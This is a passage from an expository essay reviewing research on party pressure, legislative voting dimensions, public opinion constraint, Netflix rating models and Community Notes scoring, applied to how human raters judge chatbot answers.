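No amount of voting data can distinguish constant party pressure from a member's own position. If leaders push a member with ideal point γ by s units toward the party's side on every vote, the chance of a yes vote is Φ(α + β(γ + s)), the same as for a member with ideal point γ + s who faces no pressure. For example, a Democrat at −0.5 whose leaders always add a push of −0.5 will vote like a member at −1 who faces no pressure. A separate cutting line for each party can detect pressure only if the pressure is stronger on some votes than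 on others.

Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, made this argument against McCarty and colleagues, although Poole had co-written both papers. They built a test around the Rice index, an old measure of party difference:

Rice index = |share of Democrats voting yes − share of Republicans voting yes|

Their model predicts the index on each vote from the members' ideal points, and they check whether the actual index differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain. Suppose the House has 240 Democrats and 195 Republicans, and the model gives each Democrat a 0.8 chance and each Republican a 0.2 chance of voting for the more liberal side. The expected index is 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. At the usual 5 percent level, an index above 0.68 would suggest more party pressure than usual, and one below 0.52 would suggest less.

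Cox and Poole applied the test to House votes from 1877 to 1999 that divided members at a point between the two party medians. If pressure had been constant, about 5 percent of the indexes should have been surprising, but the share was higher in every House except that of 1905–1907. With a stricter version of the test, which allows for error in the estimates, they still found some evidence of party influence in 22 of the 33 Houses before 1943 and in 27 of the 28 after.

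These figures are a poor measure of how strong the parties were. By the stricter standard, the test detects no party influence in the Houses around 1900, when Speakers were so powerful that people called them czars. Cox and Poole expected this, because leaders who press equally hard on every vote leave no variation for the test to detect. They would expect similar results for the British House of Commons, where party discipline is strong.

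The kinds of votes that divide the parties more than expected are more informative. For the years from 1953 on, Cox and Poole compared ordinary policy votes with votes on procedure, on the organization of the House, and on taxes and welfare. Between 1953 and 1960 they found almost no difference, apart from elections of the Speaker. In those years the Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor, was largely independent of the majority party. The majority gained more control over it in 1961, and further reforms followed in 1973. From 1973 to 1999, about 11 more members voted with their party on ordinary procedural votes than on a comparable policy vote. The difference was about 15 members on special rules, which set the terms for debating a bill, and 20 to 40 on organizational votes.

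With two dimensions instead of one, the effects on procedural and organizational votes in the later period fall to between 4 and 12 members out of 435. Effects this small are consistent with McCarty and colleagues' finding that separate cutting lines add little. But special rules can decide which amendments members vote on, so a few extra votes on those rules can change what later appears in the record. Party discipline and agenda control can work together in this way, and a leader who wins the procedural vote may have less need to press members on the bill itself.

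Elections of the Speaker help test whether the main dimension measures ideology or party loyalty, because they concern power rather than policy. From 1961 to 1972, under the one-dimensional model, about 82 members would have had to switch sides to turn an ordinary policy vote into the party-line vote that elected the Speaker. The votes Frances Lee studied, which had no ideological content, raise the same question.

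An earlier method, from Snyder and Groseclose (2000), estimated members' positions using only lopsided votes, on the assumption that party leaders don't pressure members when the outcome is certain. It then tested whether party helped predict the close votes. Cox and Poole tried this second stage on 500 simulated votes with no party influence, and it wrongly found an effect in 42 percent of them. The method fits a straight line to probabilities that follow a curve, and its errors correlate with party. When Cox and Poole still estimated positions from lopsided votes but used their own test on the House of 1977–78, the share of close votes with party effects fell from 56 percent to 28 percent, which is still well above what chance would produce.

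Canen and Kendall estimate that party control accounted for about 40 percent of the polarization in legislative voting during what they call a critical inflection point in American polarization. Their model also represents leaders' choices about which proposals to pursue, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how leaders and members behave. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the gap between the parties would remain without party control.

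### The Confederate House and nonpartisan Nebraska

A legislature without parties avoids some of these problems because its members' scores don't conceal constant party pressure. The best-known example is the Confederate Congress, which sat during the American Civil War. Jenkins and Napolio, in *Political Parties, Congressional Politics, and the American Civil War*, describe the comparison with the US Congress as a natural experiment. The Confederacy copied nearly all the institutions of the US Congress but had no party system. In both legislatures, most recorded votes were on the same five issues: conscription, habeas corpus, slavery, the seizure of private goods for the army, and paying for the war.

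Jenkins and Napolio summarize a study by Jenkins (1999) that scaled votes in the US and Confederate Houses and found significantly more structure in the US House. In *Examining the Robustness of Ideological Voting* (2000), Jenkins followed members who had moved from the US House to the Confederate House. Poole had argued that members of Congress "die in their ideological boots", meaning that their positions hardly change over a career. The members who moved showed little such stability. Jenkins concluded that members' positions normally stay stable because of a strong party system.

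Jenkins (1999), in *Examining Contemporary Congressional Theories Historically*, traced the Confederacy's lack of parties to the convention that wrote its constitution. Democrats had a majority there and used it to ban protective tariffs and central funding for roads, canals and similar projects, the two main issues on which the rival Whig party was built. So the Confederacy lost its parties and two of the issues that had divided them at the same time. Its voting may have lacked structure because no parties organized the members, or because those issues were gone.

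This matters most for the members who changed legislatures. They left behind their parties, their northern colleagues and much of the prewar agenda, and losing any of these could explain why their old positions no longer predicted their votes. The comparison of the two wartime Houses is stronger because their members faced similar questions in the same years, but a vote on conscription may have meant something different in a new state fighting for its survival.

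Nebraska is a more recent case. Its legislature has had a single, officially nonpartisan chamber since 1937. According to Seth Masket in Good Authority, a political science site, ballots carry no party labels, the chamber has no party caucuses or majority and minority leaders, and members elect the speaker by secret ballot. In *The Influence of Party*, Wright and Schaffner (2002) compared Nebraska's legislature with the Kansas Senate, which is similar in many ways but has ordinary parties. They examined candidates' campaign positions and members' votes, and concluded that in Nebraska "the clear structure found in partisan politics disappears."

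Wright and Schaffner found different results for candidates and for votes, according to a set of anonymous graduate notes, Wikisum's *Wright and Schaffner*. They had expected candidates' positions to be less tightly aligned in Nebraska than in Kansas. The positions were, but only slightly, and in both states they fell mainly along a single dimension closely tied to party. The states differed clearly in roll-call votes, where party explained the main division among members in Kansas but appeared only as a second dimension in Nebraska.

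This evidence complicates both sides of the argument about raters. Nebraska's candidates lined up from left to right on a campaign questionnaire even without party labels on the ballot, which supports the reply that ideology organizes political opinion anyway. But when some of them took office and voted on particular bills without party leaders, their choices were less aligned than their questionnaire answers, and party no longer explained the main division. Raters, like Nebraska's legislators, make many small decisions without party leaders, though a contested policy question put to a chatbot may be closer to a campaign questionnaire.

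The anonymous notes also question the article's explanation. Wright and Schaffner argue that parties create the single dimension by bundling issues to win elections. If elections in the two states produced candidates with much the same pattern of opinions, the difference in voting must arise after the election. The two chambers may record votes for different purposes. A party in Kansas may call a vote to embarrass its opponents, while Nebraska's members have an incentive to look nonpartisan. According to the notes, the article's data suggest that the chambers have very different habits in calling votes. If so, part of the contrast may come from which disagreements are put to a recorded vote.

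### Party lines without party leaders

Shor and McCarty (2011), in *The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures*, collected roll-call votes from every state legislature from the mid-1990s onward and placed members on a common scale using a survey answered by candidates in many states. The blog post *Nebraska* (2010) quotes a working paper from the same project, which reports an APRE of 27 percent for a one-dimensional model of Nebraska. On a vote that splits the state's 49 members 29 to 20, a model with that APRE would misclassify about 15 choices. The fit is poor, as Wright and Schaffner's argument predicts, but it was even worse in Arkansas, Louisiana, West Virginia and Wyoming, which all have partisan legislatures. A two-dimensional model gave similar results.

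Having parties on the ballot is evidently not enough to make voting one-dimensional. Parties may have this effect mainly where two of them compete closely, since a party with a very large majority can let its members disagree and still pass bills. Democrats in Arkansas and Republicans in Wyoming had such majorities for much of this period. If so, part of Wright and Schaffner's argument would still hold, but competition would matter more than the formal status of parties.

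In the same working paper, Shor and McCarty found that Nebraska was more polarized than 17 other state chambers and that it polarized faster than 75 others between 1996 and 2008. To compare it with partisan states, they used the average distance between members, which doesn't require party labels. This measure can have the same value for two camps as for a wide spread. The average distance is about 1 if half the members are at −1 and half at +1, and also if members are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. The figures therefore show that members moved apart, but do not by themselves show that they formed two groups.

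Masket and Shor (2014), in *Polarization without Parties*, used interviews and campaign finance records to study how Nebraska's legislature polarized. Nebraska adopted term limits in 2000, and they began to force members out in 2006. Many long-held seats came open, and the state parties recruited candidates to fill them. Republican leaders looked for firm conservatives and Democratic leaders for reliable liberals. Donors who once gave to candidates of both parties increasingly gave to only one. A former state Republican chairman told the researchers, "We were trying to partisanize the legislature." By Masket's account, Nebraska's legislature overtook Kansas's in partisanship in 2010 and polarized faster than any other state's over the decade.

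Using roll-call data from 1993 to 2016, Olson and Rogowski (2019) found in *Legislative Term Limits and Polarization* that term limits also led to more polarized voting across state legislatures. This makes it less likely that Nebraska's change was a local accident. The state's nonpartisan rules were not enough to keep party divisions out, because they governed what happened inside the chamber and the parties could still influence who entered it.

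An older case raises doubts about whether members need party leaders in the chamber. Rohr and Martin (2025), in *The State and the Emergence of the First American Party System*, studied votes in the New York State Assembly between 1788 and 1803 and records on some 600 legislators. There were no whips or central campaign funds, and in a typical session about 60 percent of members had not served in the previous one. Rohr and Martin identified members' parties from election tickets, biographies and historians' accounts, so the party labels did not depend on the votes. In most sessions, nearly all members fell into two large voting blocs, which matched the Federalists and their opponents. One dimension correctly classified 77 percent of members' votes on average, and a second added 4 percentage points.

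The 77 percent is hard to judge without knowing how many choices would have been classified correctly by always guessing that a member voted with the majority. Party explained much of members' positions at the beginning, middle and end of the period, but less in between. Still, these were high levels of coordination for a legislature of part-time members who mostly stayed a year or two.

Rohr and Martin then looked for what brought the blocs together, and found the answer in the subjects of the votes. They compared the 143 votes on which the parties differed most, by more than 80 percentage points, with the 142 on which they differed least, by less than 6. About 73 percent of the most partisan votes concerned the rules of government, such as election procedures and control over appointments, compared with 18 percent of the least partisan votes. None of the most partisan votes concerned what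 Rohr and Martin class as social questions, such as poverty, morality and slavery, compared with 18 percent of the least partisan votes. Social class did not explain the blocs, since members of the two parties had similar jobs and wealth, and about 35 percent in each owned slaves.

The three periods of strong party voting also coincided with fights over power. The first was over the new federal constitution, the second over a disputed election for governor, and the third over a council that filled most public jobs in the state. New York's legislators wanted to act together on who would hold office, so they did not need whips. On many issues that people usually consider ideological, they did not divide by party.

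This weakens the claim that one-dimensional voting requires formal discipline, but it gives less support to the idea that ideology would organize raters' judgments in the same way. Members of the Assembly could win jobs and elections by staying together, but a rater who prefers one answer about taxes gains nothing from another rater's choice of an answer about immigration. The New York "parties" also had some formal organization. Electoral committees existed by 1792, and by 1801 both sides had a hierarchy of committees from the state down to the towns.

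### Which part of party politics matters

Parties choose candidates, help pay for campaigns, lead members in the chamber and influence the agenda. A legislature can have some of these party functions without the others, so the label "nonpartisan" doesn't show which are missing.

| Legislature | Party activity outside the chamber | Party leaders inside | Pattern of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House in the Civil War | Yes | Yes | More structure than in the Confederate House |
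| Confederate House | No party system | No | Little structure |
| Kansas Senate, as Wright and Schaffner found it | Yes | Yes | Party is the main division |
| Nebraska, as Wright and Schaffner found it | No labels on ballots, but candidates' positions followed party | No | Party is only a second dimension |
| Nebraska after term limits took effect | Parties recruit and fund candidates | No | Growing party division |
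| New York Assembly, 1788–1803 | Tickets and, from 1792, committees | No whips | Two blocs, strongest in fights over power |

New York and Nebraska's later legislature suggest that organization outside a legislature can divide it along party lines even if nobody leads the parties inside. Nebraska's earlier legislature suggests that candidates with aligned opinions don't always vote that way once elected. But these are only a few cases, and the legislatures differ in their size, agenda and rules for recording votes. They also differ in how they came to have strong or weak parties, as the Confederate convention shows.

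Studies that follow the same people or the same chamber give better evidence of cause, but they don't rule out other explanations. Members choose whether to switch parties, and some may switch because their views have already changed. The House became more partisan on procedural votes after the reforms of 1961 and 1973, which fits the idea that leaders used their new powers. But southern politics was changing over civil rights in the same years, and the parties might have grown more united even without the reforms. A better test would have legislators answer the same policy questions in private and on the floor, with party leaders pressuring a random selection of them. Among the legislative studies, Wright and Schaffner's comparison of campaign positions and votes comes closest to this, but the positions and votes don't cover the same questions, and only winning candidates get to vote.

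The records therefore support the objection that congressional voting is a poor guide to raters, but for a broader reason than party discipline. Voting tended to be most clearly one-dimensional where people had something to win by acting together, or where someone had selected them for their loyalty to one side. Raters usually have nothing to win by acting together, but they can still be selected. Nebraska's parties got a more partisan legislature by changing who ran for office. Similarly, a company that recruited its raters mainly from among political activists might get ratings that split along party lines without telling anyone what to prefer.

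## Surveys that put the same questions to politicians and the public

Marble and Tyler found that one dimension predicts Americans' policy opinions at least as well as any larger number, so the public's answers don't need more dimensions than senators' votes do. They might if one-dimensional voting in Congress came only from party discipline and control of the agenda, since people who answer a survey have no party leader telling them what to say. The finding is therefore the strongest general reply to the argument that Congress is a special case. But a person's position on that dimension reveals much less about their other opinions than a senator's does.

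### Predicting hidden answers

Marble and Tyler use a form of held-out prediction. Their data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. They hide 10 percent of the cells at random, fit a model to the other 90 percent, and use it to predict the hidden answers. They hide single cells rather than whole rows or columns because estimating a person's ideal point requires some of that person's answers, and estimating how a question divides people requires some answers to that question. For their main results, they split the cells into ten groups and repeat the process ten times, hiding a different group each time.

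Marble and Tyler tested how well models with up to 25 dimensions predicted hidden answers, because an extra dimension that only fits noise doesn't improve those predictions. They used Senate votes from 2005–2007 and 28 questions from the 2012 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. For the public, predictions got worse after the first dimension. For senators, they got worse after the third, but the second and third brought no statistically significant gain. The method can detect more dimensions when they exist, since it recovered the true number in simulated data, and similar models have been used to find dozens in film ratings.

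Marble and Tyler measured constraint by comparing the one-dimensional model with one that has no ideal points and predicts the same answer for everyone on a given question.

| Who answered | What they answered | Correct with one dimension | Gain over the model without ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senators | Roll-call votes, 2005–2007 | Nearly 90% | About 20 points |
| State legislators | Anonymous policy survey | About 83% | More than 20 points |
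| Candidates for office | Public questionnaire | About 75% | Less than 10 points |
| Public | 2012 American National Election Study | 69% | 7 points |
| Public | 2012 survey about bills in Congress | 71% | 8 points |

Adding one dimension removes a larger share of the prediction errors in the Senate than among the public. In the Senate, the model without ideal points gets about 30 of every 100 votes wrong, and one dimension corrects about 20 of them, or 67 percent. In the first public survey, the model without ideal points gets 38 of every 100 answers wrong, and one dimension corrects 7 of them, or about 18 percent. In the second, one dimension corrects 8 of 37, or about 22 percent.

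The candidates don't fit this contrast, because their answers were not much more predictable than the public's. Marble and Tyler suspect that poor data is the reason. The questionnaire's wording changed between states and years, and 79 percent of the table of answers was empty.

### The same bills, and a survey without whips

The gap might come from the setting, since a Senate vote has consequences and someone filling in a survey may hardly think about the question. It might also come from differences in the topics, or from senators being older, richer and better educated than most people, which could make their answers more predictable. Marble and Tyler checked these explanations by comparing politicians and members of the public who had answered the same questions.

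The survey about bills asked about 54,000 people how they would vote on ten proposals, including the repeal of the Affordable Care Act and approval of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Marble and Tyler matched these to recorded Senate votes. Using one dimension to predict votes raised accuracy from under 60 percent to nearly 90 percent among senators, and from 63 to 71 percent among the public. In a subsample chosen to resemble the Senate demographically, accuracy rose from 63 to 79 percent, so demographic differences explain only part of the gap.

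The other comparison used a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, in which 225 state legislators answered anonymously and 997 members of the public answered many of the same questions. The legislators' answers were still quite predictable, but the public's were not.

Party whips could not see how the legislators answered the survey, yet one dimension predicted their answers nearly as well as it predicted senators' votes. Party pressure during votes is therefore probably not the main reason that politicians' positions fit one dimension. Parties may instead recruit people who already hold the full set of positions, as they did in Nebraska after term limits, or politicians may come to believe what they spend their careers defending. Marble and Tyler themselves conclude that politicians organize politics more systematically than most citizens do.

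### What shared questions leave in place

Asking senators and the public about the same bills holds the agenda constant but doesn't remove its influence. Congress had already taken up these proposals, and the parties had publicly fought over many of them. The tenth proposal, the Bowles–Simpson budget plan, had no matching Senate vote because it never reached the floor. The comparison shows that the public is less constrained than the Senate on the kind of question Congress takes up, but it can't show how many dimensions it would take to describe public opinion on questions that no party had chosen or taken a side on.

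Marble and Tyler also attribute part of the pattern to parties. They suggest that political opinion has fewer dimensions than taste in entertainment because parties "neatly organize policies into two competing bundles." Their reply is therefore less opposed to the original objection than it first appears, since parties can influence which opinions voters hold together even though they can't discipline voters.

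The number of questions on each subject also matters, because a dimension can show up only if several questions depend on it. Suppose a survey asks one question on each of 28 subjects, and people have firm views on every subject, which are unrelated except for a weak left-right leaning. Held-out prediction will detect only the leaning, because apart from it, a person's other answers don't help predict their view on, say, fishing quotas. If the survey asked five questions on each subject, 28 more dimensions could appear even though people's views were the same.

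Marble and Tyler use "idiosyncratic" for whatever the shared dimension does not explain. In a survey with few questions per subject, that category includes both careless answers and real convictions. One way to separate them is to ask the same people the same questions again.

### Firm opinions that don't fit the line

The debate goes back to a 1964 essay by Philip Converse, which introduced the term "constraint." Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with ordinary voters and found that the candidates' opinions on different issues were much more closely connected. Few voters seemed to organize their views from liberal to conservative, and some answered as if at random. Others based their views on several policies on sympathy or hostility toward a social group, such as Black Americans, and these views had little to do with their other opinions.

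Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey questions can make steady opinions look unstable. Freeze and Montgomery took up this defense of the public in *Static stability and evolving constraint* (2016), using surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that questioned the same people repeatedly. They found that preferences were surprisingly stable in all three periods and that people's thinking became more ideological over time.

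But stable opinions need not be ideological. Broockman argued in 2016 that many apparent moderates have strong views, some liberal and some conservative. Someone who wants to ban all gun sales and end all government spending on health care lands in the middle of a left-right scale, although neither view is moderate. Broockman's survey offered up to seven policies on each issue, running from one extreme to the other. On a typical issue, only 18 percent of people chose a policy more moderate than those of the two parties, and people with mixed views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives.

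Broockman had put the questions to many of the same people twice, in January and February 2014. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used the repeated answers to split each response into three parts:

response = βγ + ν + ε

As in the model of votes, γ is the person's ideal point and β is how strongly the issue depends on it. ν (nu) is how far the person's lasting view on that issue differs from what the ideal point predicts, and ε (epsilon) is whatever changed between the two surveys. On average, ideology accounted for 14 percent of the variation in responses, lasting personal views for 42 percent, and instability for 45 percent (figures are rounded). With two surveys, Lauderdale and colleagues could not tell careless answers from real changes of mind.

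By this estimate, about three quarters of the stable variation in people's opinions is unrelated to their left-right position. For example, people gave fairly steady answers about immigration, but their positions on other issues barely predicted those answers. Ideology mattered most on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care. When Lauderdale and colleagues applied a simpler version of the model to the legislators and citizens in Broockman's surveys, ideology explained 55 percent of the variation among legislators and 15 percent among citizens. This result agrees well with Marble and Tyler's comparison, although the two methods measure different things.

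The two studies agree less about the number of dimensions. Adding a second one raised the share that Lauderdale and colleagues attribute to ideology from 14 to 24 percent, but Marble and Tyler found no benefit from it. One likely reason is that the 24 percent describes answers used to fit the model, while Marble and Tyler tested their models on answers held back from fitting. A weak second dimension could exist without improving predictions, because a couple of dozen answers per person may be too few to locate people on it precisely.

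### Are people in the middle really moderate?

Hare, Highton and Jones (2021), in *The Space of American Public Opinion*, accept Broockman's warning about averages. To avoid the problem, they start from how much each pair of people disagrees. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then add up the squared differences between the two people's answers to each question.

Suppose one person answers 0 and 1 on two questions, and another answers 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, but their disagreement is 1 + 1 = 2, the largest possible. Two people who both answer 0.5 and 0.5 also average 0.5 but do not disagree at all. Hare and colleagues then use multidimensional scaling to place people on a map so that those who disagree more are further apart, much as one could reconstruct a map from a table of distances between cities. If disagreement on each issue were unrelated to disagreement on the others,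 the map would need many dimensions.

In three surveys, including Broockman's, adding dimensions beyond the first two or three improved the maps' fit only slightly. The maps fitted the real answers better than randomly shuffled ones, but the fit depended heavily on respondents' political knowledge. In the 2012 American National Election Study, people's positions on a two-dimensional map explained 64 percent of the variation in a measure of moral traditionalism among the most knowledgeable third of respondents, but only 12 percent among the least knowledgeable third.

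Some people near the center were moderates. Those whose disagreements fitted the map well gave few extreme answers, while those whose disagreements fitted it badly gave more, both left-wing and right-wing.

One dimension was also nearly enough to predict presidential votes. But a presidential vote is mostly a choice between two parties, so any measure of what divides the parties should predict it well. A rater comparing two explanations of zoning law isn't choosing between parties. Hare and colleagues state that they are not claiming high levels of constraint. Their results are compatible with a public that shares a few dimensions but often departs from them.

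Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, conclude that most people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers to survey questions have centrist views. They sort respondents into three types, according to which of three models best predicts each person's answers. The first type follows a left-right line, the second has genuine views that don't follow it, and the third answers at random. They place about 73 percent of more than 280,000 respondents in the first type.

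One check used two questions about the minimum wage. People the model placed near the center of the line were the most likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, as real centrists would.

In a critique also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the 73 percent comes largely from the model's geometry. The model lets people of the first type sit anywhere along a line, but everyone of the second type must share one set of probabilities, which amounts to a single point. Someone who is liberal on economics and conservative on abortion may be close to that point, but someone with the opposite combination will be far from it. The model will probably assign the person with the opposite combination to the middle of the line, the nearest position available.

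To measure the problem, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 people, a third of whom had unrelated views on 15 subjects. The model assigned three quarters of those people to the left-right type and placed them disproportionately near the middle of the left-right line. The 73 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of people a line describes well.

Even if it were, it would not conflict with the finding that ideology explains only 14 percent of the variation in responses. Fowler and colleagues point out that people of the first type can still answer individual questions for idiosyncratic reasons, so a line can describe someone better than the other two simple descriptions do and still predict their answers poorly.

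### Learning which opinions go together

Opposing gun control does not logically require a person to favor lower taxes. People may connect the two positions because both follow from some deeper value, or because they have learned that their party supports both. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which position their side takes.

The importance of political knowledge fits the second explanation. In the study by Lauderdale and colleagues, ideology explained 23 percent of the variation among the more knowledgeable half of respondents and 12 percent among the rest. Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney found in 2019 that knowing where the parties stand largely explains who has stable ideological views, and that only about 20 to 40 percent of people have such views. But knowledgeable people might think harder about what their values imply, so these patterns don't prove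 that parties are the cause.

Fowler and colleagues mention an experiment in which Alexander Coppock and Donald Green changed people's positions on one issue and found no systematic effect on their positions on related issues. This is what one would expect if people learn their positions from their party one at a time. But it could also happen if those positions rest on a deeper value, since an argument can change someone's mind about the minimum wage without changing that value.

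Comparisons between countries provide stronger evidence. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto examined surveys from nearly 100 countries and found that opinion rarely follows a single left-right dimension. Often, people who are more conservative on economic issues tend to be less conservative on cultural ones. If human psychology alone tied the two kinds of conservatism together, the relationship should have the same direction in most countries.

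Belgium has many parties and is usually governed by coalitions, so its voters don't choose between two large bundles of policies. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026) analyzed more than six million sessions on Belgian websites that match voters to parties. Users agreed or disagreed with 25 to 35 policy statements in each of twelve questionnaires. The designers had kept statements that clearly separated the parties, which should have made a left-right pattern easier to find.

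Even so, the average correlation between two statements in the most popular questionnaire was only 0.15, ignoring its sign. The first dimension explained 14 percent of the variation in answers, and four dimensions together explained about 32 percent. Only opinions on immigration were closely connected. Mongrain and Walgrave call Belgian opinion "non-dimensional" and found similar results in Ireland.

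They also asked party leaders about the same statements and report much stronger correlations, averaging 0.34 among the seven Flemish leaders. The small sample weakens this comparison. If seven people answered at random, with three agreeing and four disagreeing on each statement, the ordinary correlation between two statements would also average 0.34, ignoring its sign. Mongrain and Walgrave use a different correlation, designed for yes-or-no answers, but small samples inflate that one too. The leaders' answers were not entirely random, since the statements that went together among leaders tended to go together among voters as well. But the American surveys, with 225 legislators, are better evidence of a gap between politicians and the public.

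The low correlations among Belgian voters don't depend on the leaders, and they suggest that the single American dimension is partly a result of American party competition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Mongrain and Walgrave didn't use Marble and Tyler's method of choosing the number of dimensions by predicting hidden answers, and with millions of users they could easily detect even a very weak second dimension. Still, the claim that ideology organizes opinion with or without parties looks much less secure outside the United States.

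Raters in the United States may well have learned the parties' bundles of positions before they start comparing answers. A developer could then find a left-right dimension in their judgments about gun control or taxes, even though no party has any say in the ratings. Raters would have no bundle to apply to a question that the parties have never taken up.

### From a position to a single judgment

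Suppose raters were like the citizens in Lauderdale and colleagues' study, with ideology accounting for 14 percent of the variation in their responses. The correlation between a rater's ideal point and a single response is then the square root of 0.14, or 0.37. If a yes-or-no question divided the raters evenly, someone who knew a rater's exact ideal point would predict the answer correctly about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. For legislators, with 55 percent, the figure would be about 77 percent. (These calculations assume that responses follow a normal curve.)

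Even the rater's own earlier answer to the same question would correctly predict the later one only about 69 percent of the time, because so much of the variation in answers is unstable. Better scaling could not remove that limit, so a developer would need clearer questions or several answers from the same rater.

The line predicts totals much better. If raters answered 50 such questions and were scored on how often they chose the conservative answer, their ideal points would explain about 83 percent of the variation in scores. Personal reasons that push a rater left on one question and right on another mostly cancel out over 50 questions. This helps explain how one dimension can predict presidential votes well and individual opinions badly. A developer could use such a scale to check whether a pool of raters leans left overall, but it would predict a particular rater's missing judgments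 poorly.

The developer also could not rely on the judgments of the rater in the middle of the scale alone. On a question where 60 percent of raters would say yes, a rater exactly at the median has about a 61 percent chance of saying yes, and so disagrees with the majority almost two times in five. To learn what the majority thinks of an answer, the developer would have to ask a fair number of raters about it.

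All of these figures come from prominent national issues, and Americans have had years to learn where the parties stand on them. Lauderdale and colleagues expect opinions on less prominent issues to be less ideological and less stable. Most chatbot requests concern matters far more obscure than Medicare, so even 62 percent is probably too optimistic for most ratings.

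## Large rating systems without parties: films and Community Notes

Political surveys ask each person a few dozen questions, mostly about issues the parties already fight over. Some online rating systems are more like comparing AI answers, because they collect millions of judgments on small, separate items and no party directs the raters. Film ratings have dozens of dimensions. Community Notes, in which X users rate notes that other users have added to posts, seems to have about two, and the main one is left versus right.

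### Dozens of dimensions in film ratings

*Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Salakhutdinov and Mnih, 2008) uses about 100 million one- to five-star ratings that 480,189 Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films. The model assigns each customer and each film a list of numbers, one for each dimension. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, as the voting model does with β and γ.

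They fitted the model in two ways. The plain version uses the single best set of numbers. The Bayesian version averages the predictions of many sets that fit reasonably well, so a handful of ratings is less likely to sway its predictions too much. The table gives the typical error, in stars, on ratings that were not used to fit either version.

| Dimensions | Plain version | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
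| 30 | 0.9154 | 0.8994 |
| 40 | 0.9135 | 0.8968 |
| 60 | 0.9150 | 0.8954 |
| 150 | 0.9178 | 0.8931 |
| 300 | 0.9231 | 0.8920 |

The plain version predicts best with 40 dimensions and then slowly gets worse. The Bayesian version is still improving at 300.

Marble and Tyler use these results to defend their finding that one dimension is enough for American political opinion. Closely related models of film ratings don't start to overfit until they have 30 or 60 dimensions, so the low number in politics is unlikely to come from a general tendency of such models to overfit after a dimension or two.

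The Netflix results show that the method can find many dimensions, but they show less about how much those dimensions matter. Going from 30 to 300 dimensions reduces the Bayesian version's error by less than 1 percent, so most of the added dimensions must contribute very little. The smallest model in the comparison has 30 dimensions, so we can't tell how well one or five would have done. The formula also has no separate terms for how good a film is or how generously a person rates, so a dimension or two may be capturing those differences.

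### The amount of data matters too

Netflix had far more data on each person than political surveys typically do. The average customer in its training data had rated 209 films, while Marble and Tyler had about 25 answers per person from the 2012 American National Election Study.

Suppose a dimension accounts for 2 percent of the variation in each answer, and an analyst already knows how every item relates to it. If everything else is noise, the share of the variation in people's positions that the analyst can recover from n answers is

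0.02n ÷ (0.02n + 0.98)

This gives 34 percent for 25 answers and 81 percent for 209. In practice the analyst must also estimate how each item relates to the dimension, which adds error. A weak dimension could therefore improve predictions for films but be useless in a survey, even if its strength were the same in both.

Marble and Tyler's simulated data sets were about as large as their real ones, which partly answers this objection. But the simulations test the method only on dimensions as strong as the simulated ones. A better comparison would be a political rating system with as much data as Netflix, and Community Notes comes close.

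### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X wants to display notes that people with different views find helpful, so a simple average won't do. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the scoring model when the company was still Twitter:

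predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ (mu) is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters call notes helpful in general. The rater intercept iᵤ is higher for generous raters and lower for harsh ones. The note intercept iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ are positions on a line. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

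For example, suppose μ is 0.30, a slightly generous rater on the left has an intercept of 0.05 and a factor of −0.6, and a slightly harsh rater on the right has an intercept of −0.05 and a factor of 0.6.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Note factor | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Left rater | 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.71 | 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.75 |
| Right rater | 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.73 | 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.05 |

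The left rater likes B a little more than A, but B's appeal comes from its slant. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, so A would pass and B would not. The fitting procedure penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note therefore gets a high intercept only if raters with different factors approve of it.

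This is the formula q + wf, used earlier for chatbot answers that differ in quality and slant, with added terms for the overall mean and the rater's generosity. A developer could score AI answers this way, but would have to decide which raters count as neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone cannot determine this.

In their example, three raters sit at −0.5, 0 and 2. A left-leaning note (factor −1) has a quality of 0.8, and a right-leaning note (factor 1) has a quality of 0.6. Moving the zero point one unit to the right changes the raters' positions to −1.5, −1 and 1, lowers the left-leaning note's quality to −0.2 and raises the right-leaning note's to 1.6. Every predicted rating stays the same, but the right-leaning note now ranks first. Gamba and colleagues show that the usual penalties put the zero point somewhere between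 true neutrality and the average rater. If quality is unrelated to slant, the resulting scores are right only when the average rater is neutral, so the choice of raters affects which answers look unbiased.

### One factor by design

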